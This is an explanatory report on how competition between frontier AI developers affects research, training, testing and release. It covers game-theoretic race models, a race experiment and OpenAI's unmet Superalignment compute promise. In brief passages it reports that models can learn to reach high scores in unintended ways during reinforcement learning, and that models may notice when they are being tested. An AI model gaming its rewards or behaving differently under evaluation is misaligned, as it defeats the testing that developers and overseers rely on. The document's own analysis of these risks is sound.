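# How competition shapes AI developers' choices in research, training, testing and release

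## The stages of AI development and the pressures on them

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others are close behind. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies compete for customers, investors, staff and chips, and their governments compete with each other. As in any industry, competition brings better and cheaper products. It also puts companies that delay at a disadvantage, and much of the work that makes a model safer takes time.

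Specialists rank competition high among the risks from AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody changed course. These figures are beliefs that can't be checked against past frequencies. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 10% or below, while five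 other risks stayed above 10%, so the panel seems to think that people can reduce the risk from competition.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a program with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers take it through six stages, and competition could influence the decisions they make at each one.

The first stage is *research*. Staff try out new designs, data and training methods on small models, where mistakes waste few resources, and keep what looks likely to work at full size. Other researchers study how models fail, how they work inside and how to keep them within limits. Both groups need the same scarce specialists and the same *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train, study and run models. Managers therefore decide what to study and how to divide the compute. They also decide what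 to publish. Publishing a safety finding helps the whole field, but it may give a rival a useful technique or embarrass the company by exposing a flaw in its own product.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest training run. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of fragments gives the model a broad knowledge of language, code and the world. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, though it labels these estimates speculative. A run like that occupies a huge stock of chips for weeks or months, so a developer risks a lot by starting one and finds it hard to stop halfway.

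The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software. A program or another model scores the result, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models learn to work through long tasks with tools like a web browser, but they can also learn to get high scores in ways the developer didn't intend. When that happens, the developer has to choose between continuing the training and stopping to find out why.

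In *testing*, teams measure what the model can do, including what it could do for a criminal, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. The developer must decide how long to test and which results would be bad enough to stop a release. More time helps only up to a point. In the prospectus it prepared in 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what a test can show, according to Wang and Soni, the Reuters reporters who reviewed the document. Anthropic also said that some capabilities may be discovered only after customers have the model.

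*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is on sale. Staff have it write code, run experiments and help to build its successor. *Recursive self-improvement* occurs when AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that this is starting to happen across the industry. Developers must decide when a model is safe enough to use in-house. Outsiders see little of this decision, and developers face considerable temptation to use a model early, since a stronger assistant speeds up every other stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

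*Release* makes the model available to the public or to selected users. The developer chooses when to release it, to whom and in what form. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The stages overlap a good deal. Developers test early versions during training, use a model internally before testing is finished, and start on the next model before releasing the current one. A company that postpones a release but keeps training the successor therefore loses some sales without necessarily slowing its technical progress. Stopping a training run does set back that progress, though customers may never notice.

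### What the companies compete for

The first pressure comes from customers, because their payments fund the rest of the work. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, Wang and Soni report. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Disappointing models may have slowed its growth in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, a slow rate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of rivals. He also mentions customers' trouble with data-retention terms and reports of a seasonal dip, so the quarter is suggestive evidence at most.

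Developers also compete for investors. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were heading for the stock market in the same year, backed by overlapping groups of sovereign wealth funds and institutions. Investors who hold shares in several of these companies can compare them after every release.

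Competition for staff has a less clear effect. Few people have run very large training runs, and they are expensive to hire. Many want to work where the best models and the most chips are, which pushes developers to move quickly. But competition for staff can also encourage caution, because technology workers have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build, and some may leave a company that looks reckless.

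Computing contracts also make idle months costly. Mowshowitz quotes Wall Street Journal figures that put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it cannot cancel. The company must pay whether or not it is training or releasing anything. But it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a delay of a few months would hurt but would hardly threaten its survival.

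The last rivalry is between states, chiefly the United States and China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This rivalry affects developers indirectly, through export rules, government contracts and officials' willingness to regulate. Companies can also cite it as a reason to move fast, which sounds better than citing revenue.

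### How close the race is

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Leads then became much shorter. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. When leads are that short, a developer that spends two extra months testing a model can lose its entire time in the lead.

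The count overstates the turnover between companies. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from the company's o1-mini, and together the two models kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

The gaps between companies are a better guide. In mid-April 2026, the best models from four American developers scored within three and a half points of each other: OpenAI's at 157.9, Anthropic's at 156.3, Google DeepMind's at 155.1 and Meta's at 154.6. xAI's newest model scored 148.9. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the four were less than three months apart. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 and doubled the spread among the four. By mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, on Epoch AI's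 figures, a gap of under two months. Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering, the work many paying customers want done.

China is further behind, by an average of seven months since 2023 in Epoch AI's comparison. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down together by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. It is less clear how much of that lead anyone would be willing to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

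### Why companies that want safety may still cut it

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, explains why companies that would all prefer safe products can end up with less safe ones. In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines, so companies have reasons to take care. These reasons are weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

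Suppose several such companies are in a race where each place is worth more than the one below it. If one company trims its safety work to go faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to trim too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly what they were at the start, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem because everyone would be better off cooperating, yet each company still expects to gain by not doing so.

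The argument depends on several conditions. Being first must bring at least a moderate advantage. Several companies must be close together, with none so far ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead. Spending on safety must speed up development less than spending the same money elsewhere would. And the companies must actually prefer the safer outcome, because otherwise they have no shared interest that competition could keep them from achieving. Askell and colleagues concede that the first condition may not hold, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they say their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios. They also don't think that every race ends badly. Drug companies hurry to market too, but regulation and liability have raised the minimum level of safety at which they can make a profit.

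The authors put the choice into a simple formula. Take two companies, each of which either keeps up an acceptable level of safety work ("cooperates") or does not ("defects"). For one of them, let *a* be the value of both cooperating, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting while the other cooperates, and *d* of both defecting. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperation is rational when

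*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

This condition is easier to satisfy when there is more trust (a higher *p*), the shared gain is larger (a higher *a*), the loss from being the only careful company is smaller (a higher *b*), the prize for defecting alone is smaller (a lower *c*) and the outcome when everyone defects is worse (a lower *d*). Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. A company should then cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A fine of 2 on any company that defects lowers *c* to 6 and *d* to 2, which reduces the threshold to one-third. If there is no fine and *c* is 12 instead of 8, no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile.

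Real companies cooperate to varying degrees, cannot see clearly what their rivals are doing, and may neglect safety without deciding to. They also compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Formal models of AI races include some of these complications.

The formula still fits the way Amodei divides his proposals. Anthropic is committing on its own to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee. This puts it at a fairly small disadvantage if no other developer follows, and it lets others check what the company does, which should increase their trust. Limits on the pace of development would put a lone adopter at a much greater disadvantage, and Amodei wants the industry to adopt them together, with government support.

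### Telling whether competition caused a choice

Competition can influence a developer's decisions, but that does not show that it influenced a particular one. A developer that tests a model for one week instead of four may be trying to release it before its competitors, but it may also think one week is enough or need the chips for something else. Three kinds of evidence help to identify whether competition was the reason, though all of them can mislead.

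The most direct evidence of competitive pressure is what developers say about it. When Amodei writes that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make AI's risks more acute, his statement carries some weight because he is describing his own industry. But developers can also use competition as an excuse for doing what they wanted to do anyway. A call for common limits may be self-interested too, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. A prospectus is somewhat better evidence, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, and a company selling shares has an incentive to tie its new models to growth.

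Internal documents and witnesses give more direct evidence of why a company made a decision. An email written the week of the decision, for example, predates the public explanation. But outsiders see only the messages that someone chose to leak or a lawyer chose to file, and one worried engineer's account may not give the reason managers acted on. Former employees know a great deal, but some have a quarrel with the company and others still hold its shares, either of which could bias their accounts.

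Release dates that fall close to a rival's are the easiest evidence of competitive pressure to find, but they are also easy to over-read. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored within a third of a point of each other on Epoch AI's index. One company may well have moved its date to match the other's, but neither can have built its model in response. The lead changes about every seven weeks, so almost any release will fall within a month of some rival's, whatever the motive. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing. The timing looks awkward, but the model must have been nearly finished when the essay appeared, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

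A case is strongest where different kinds of evidence agree and where the developer had a real alternative. Five questions, the same for every case, help to establish this:

1. What did the developer decide, and what else could it have done?
2. What were its rivals doing at the time, and did it know?
3. What reasons did it give, then and later?
4. What did the choice cost, in money, time or safety, and who paid?
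5. What did rivals do next?

The fourth and fifth questions also test the theory. If a company holds back alone and loses little, acting carefully alone is less risky than companies tend to claim. If its rivals then follow, they were more willing to cooperate than the theory's pessimistic scenarios assume.

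## What race models and a race experiment predict

Askell and colleagues' formula takes the payoffs from cooperating and defecting as given. Other researchers have tried to derive those payoffs from how much the winner gains, how many rivals there are, who bears the danger, and what each company can see of the others. Their models are useful for finding out which assumptions a claim about racing depends on, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is. The models' predictions conflict on several points that real cases could help settle.

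### Why a prize for arriving first makes safety expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. *Racing to the Precipice* calls *e* enmity, but for companies it can equally represent the value of a prize that only the winner gets.

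Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s·e* to it, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

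*s* = *µ* / (*e·n*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of one-half, and half of their races end in disaster. Five teams each settle on one-fifth, and four in five races end in disaster. If two teams care half as much about who wins (*e* = 0.5), they take full precautions. A higher *µ* also makes the race safer, because a team gains little by reducing precautions when skill mostly decides the winner.

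In the model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, about 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

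More rivals usually add to the danger too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

### Two reasons to go too fast

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which three developers choose how fast to go during a "takeoff period". This period starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer's compute doubles every six months, regardless of what the developer does. The developer divides that compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety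 research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Delay lets a developer learn more before each step, but it also adds months of exposure at each level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge reduces danger by more than the extra exposure increases it.

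How much delay does a developer get by cutting research? Gan assumes that progress depends on the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives only twice the pace. Since compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve. With these numbers, the time *T* in months that a developer needs at research share *x* follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

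At a 50% share, the square root is 1 and *T* is 18 months, as it should be. If the share halves to 25%, the square root becomes √2, or 1.41, and the bracket is 2.83 − 1 = 1.83. Multiplying the two gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Since 2 to the power of 1.84 is 3.59, *T* is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

Halving research compute therefore lengthens the takeoff period by only about four months, and a long delay requires a very deep cut. If progress were proportional to research compute, and compute did not grow, the period would double to 36 months. With progress proportional to the square root of research compute, it would grow to only about 25 months. Growing compute shortens it further, because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips.

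Gan then calculates how much cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) an extra month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. Waiting a month costs 0.25% in delayed profits. Under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competing developer at once, that is the only cost, so the industry accepts any month of delay that removes more than 0.25% of hazard.

A developer that decides alone also risks losing commercial leadership to a rival. Gan assumes that the winner of that leadership gets half of the industry's eventual value, and that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A month's delay then means a further 2.5% loss from the lower chance of winning, or 2.75% in all. The developer also has reason to hurry because a catastrophe would wipe out all three companies, but each counts only its own third of that loss. A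 month's delay must therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a developer deciding alone thinks it worthwhile. That is 33 times the figure for the industry as a whole.

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger its own speed adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
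| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan uses these scenarios to divide the added risk of racing between the contest and the shared danger. Moving from racing to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if it is done first, but only 39% if the shared-danger problem is removed first. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives triple the weight to every other reason to hurry, including the prize.

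### How much weight the numbers can bear

The catastrophe figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

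Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then set the contest to the strength that would make them do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other motives don't explain. In the main scenario this is a lot, because one more month of delay would remove 8.3% of the hazard, and the other motives justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.75%.

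That reasoning fails when the danger is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest produces a 50% research share, because impatience and shared danger already push developers above it. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that executives may go fast because they think the risk is small, whatever their rivals do.

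The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that a developer can reduce its exposure by hurrying. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research.

The 69-month figure needs similar caution, because the direction of the result is more believable than its size. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt. Gan's developers can accept one because their payoff excludes both customer income during the takeoff period and the public benefits of better models.

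### Restraint, safety quotas and shared findings

*Unilateral restraint* means that one developer holds back while its rivals remain free not to. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint does about equally well by that measure. A developer that drops to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction that a common rule of 10% would.

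Restraint by one company has some benefit, and its rivals do not speed up in response, but their response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down after a small act of restraint if the prize is more than three times the value each company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main scenario, the ratio is exactly three.

Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Developers offset part of the benefit by raising research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Gan considers the reduction modest compared with that from a common rule on pace, which would lower the chance to 4.1% with the same safety spending. But it is larger than one company could achieve by nearly giving up research. Real developers would probably offset less of the benefit, because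 spending 25% on safety and 75% on research leaves no compute for customers, and developers need customers to pay for the chips. Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it covers safety audits but not pace.

In Gan's model, more competitors make the race faster. Two developers would each devote 11% to research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would each devote 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but it divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new developer its own compute. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When more firms share the pool, each devotes a larger part of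 its resources to speed and a smaller part to safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a company that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan addresses the similar puzzle of why the American and Chinese governments are increasing investment under the kind of extreme uncertainty that normally makes investors wait.

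Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. With few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety, but with many firms they add to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for fewer, better-resourced developers, which would be an awkward policy for competition authorities. They are also more hopeful than Gan about unilateral restraint. In their model, if one firm can convince its rivals that it is committed to moving slowly, the rivals slow down too.

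Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, research would fall to the same 0.06% as under the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, which leads each to weigh the full danger against its own gain. Actual developers publish with delays and keep some research private, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals. Gan also assumes that the shared work moves at the average of the developers' efforts, so pooling findings does not in itself make anyone faster. In practice it might, and that could undo much of the benefit.

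### When restraint can last without a rule

In Gan's model, developers fix their research share at the start and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. The threshold represents progress in safety research and in institutions. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at top speed.

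In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise in a single hazard rate. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, both firms race, and no promise to keep pace with safety can last. If it is above 1, permanent racing cannot last, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even when its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last.

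In one of their examples, the hazard rate is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. That loss of only about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down. In this middle range, the obstacle is trust, the *p* in Askell and colleagues' formula. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain but does not rule out a race.

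A firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, and the rival can't see the model during that time. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, but at higher levels it can last with any delay.

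Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. But Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close can only be a reason to take more risk. Real developers make decisions every week and can respond to each other, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. Openness about progress helps most when companies have commitments they can hold each other to. If a company knows its rivals are close and does not believe any of them would match its restraint, Armstrong and colleagues' warning still applies.

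Fudenberg and Koh leave out the important option of spending more on safety to make the threshold rise faster. They also assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. Firms that gave some weight to public harm would find restraint easier.

### How a mandatory delay can backfire

Qi (2026), *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies only the choice of release date. Two firms each have a model that improves with time, and the first to release captures most of the market. Both would prefer to wait, but neither can trust the other to do so. In Qi's illustration, the first firm gets 70% of the market, and competing firms release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units. A company with no rivals would wait until 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. The firms in this example release early mostly because they fear their rival will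 release first, and much less because they ignore harm to the public.

A regulator might respond by requiring developers to wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it. Suppose the wait is 0.19 and developers may not change the model during it. Each firm then declares its model finished 0.19 earlier, so that it can still release at 0.38. The public gets the model on the same day as before, but the model has had half the development time. Its quality drops from 0.32 to 0.17 on Qi's scale, where a perfect model scores 1.

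This happens only if the rule freezes the model during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from announcing the model rather than releasing it. If developers may keep improving the model while they wait, the delay works as intended. A minimum standard avoids the problem because it applies directly to the model's quality, although Qi points out that European officials have had trouble writing such standards for AI.

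Qi assumes that a model becomes less harmful the longer its developer works on it. This fits a faulty product that needs more testing, but not a model that is dangerous because it is so capable, which is the danger that concerns Gan. Qi's result is therefore not a good argument against a rule that delays the use of such a model to give defenders or evaluators time.

### What people did in a laboratory race

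There is little direct evidence of how people behave in a race like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did.

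The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could earn along the way, and players who tied split the prize. The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk equalled the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

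Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Behaviour at 60% and 90% differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The signs in their regressions suggest more Unsafe play at 10%, as one would expect, but a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

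The opponent's last move was a better predictor of what a participant would choose. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the figure falls to 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start.

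The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one regression (*p* = 0.048). A similar regression gave a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.113). Being ahead did not make participants more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original expectations had failed, and they describe the results as exploratory. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risks in a race than alone.

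The participants resemble companies only loosely. They were individuals playing for small sums over about nine rounds, without a board, a regulator or colleagues who might object. They also had more reason to be careful than a developer does, because a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, while a developer's mistake can hurt its rivals and the public. But a developer also has a reputation to protect and far more time to think.

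### What the cases can test

The clearest disagreement is over how rivals respond when one developer holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if they believe the developer's commitment. Gan expects them to slow down only partly at best, and to speed up if the prize is smaller. Participants in the experiment tended to match their opponent, whether careful or reckless. A case in which rivals used a competitor's pause to take its customers would count against the more hopeful view.

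It is also unclear which company hurries most. In Qi's model, the faster developer gains most by releasing early, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close. The experiment gives weak evidence that the company that is behind hurries most. Qi also predicts that releases will cluster, and cites the four models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2025 as confirmation, but this cluster doesn't show much because the lead changes so often.

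If Fudenberg and Koh are right, restraint should last longer where rivals can check it quickly. Companies should find it easier to hold back a public release than to limit how they use a model in-house. Developers should become more willing to slow down alone once they believe the danger is high, for instance after a serious accident. If they do not slow down after such an accident, either they still think the risk is small or they have reached the point Dziuda described, where dropping out would not protect them.

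Gan's model also implies that a developer that spends more on safety may feel able to speed up its other research, and so lose part of the benefit. This is easy to miss in a company's announcements, and checking for it requires figures for spending on both safety and other research.

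## Research: compute promised to safety and findings kept private

Developers seldom disclose how they divide their compute between safety and other work. OpenAI did give a figure in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the compute the company then had. The team was to find ways to align *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. *Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and people who knew its work said it had never received close to that share.

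### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They announced the commitment in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and worded it in two ways. In the first paragraph, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that OpenAI would spend the same 20% "over the next four years" on superintelligence alignment, and that many teams would contribute.

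It is therefore unclear whether the compute was for the team or for work on the problem more broadly, and the amount is also unclear. "Secured to date" limits the promise to chips that OpenAI had, or had contracted for, in July 2023. This limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post left it out when it reported that the mission would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

For a fast-growing company, a fifth of all its compute is much more than a fifth of what it had at the start. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its supply doubled every year, giving 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of that total would be 300 units. A fifth of the original 100 would be 20 units. If safety received 20 units every year, it would get 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If the 20 units had to last all four years, it would get 1.3%. OpenAI could also wait until the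 fourth year to use most of the promised compute and still keep its promise.

Leike thought the promise was substantial. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted him saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the safety team, who all said the team's compute never came near 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team got an ordinary allocation far below the promised share. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. One source said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%, or whether it meant 20% a year or 5% a year.

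The team had about 25 members. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the six said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without the one member who had enough influence to win arguments over compute. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start.

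Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike gave a similar account under his own name after resigning in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

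Sutskever had announced his departure the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024).

### OpenAI's reply

That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked Altman what OpenAI was doing to meet the 20% commitment or, if it did not plan to meet it, what share of its compute went to safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company still upheld the promise. He described it as at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured, used over several years, and said it had always covered safety work throughout the company.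 In a post on X reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that it was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

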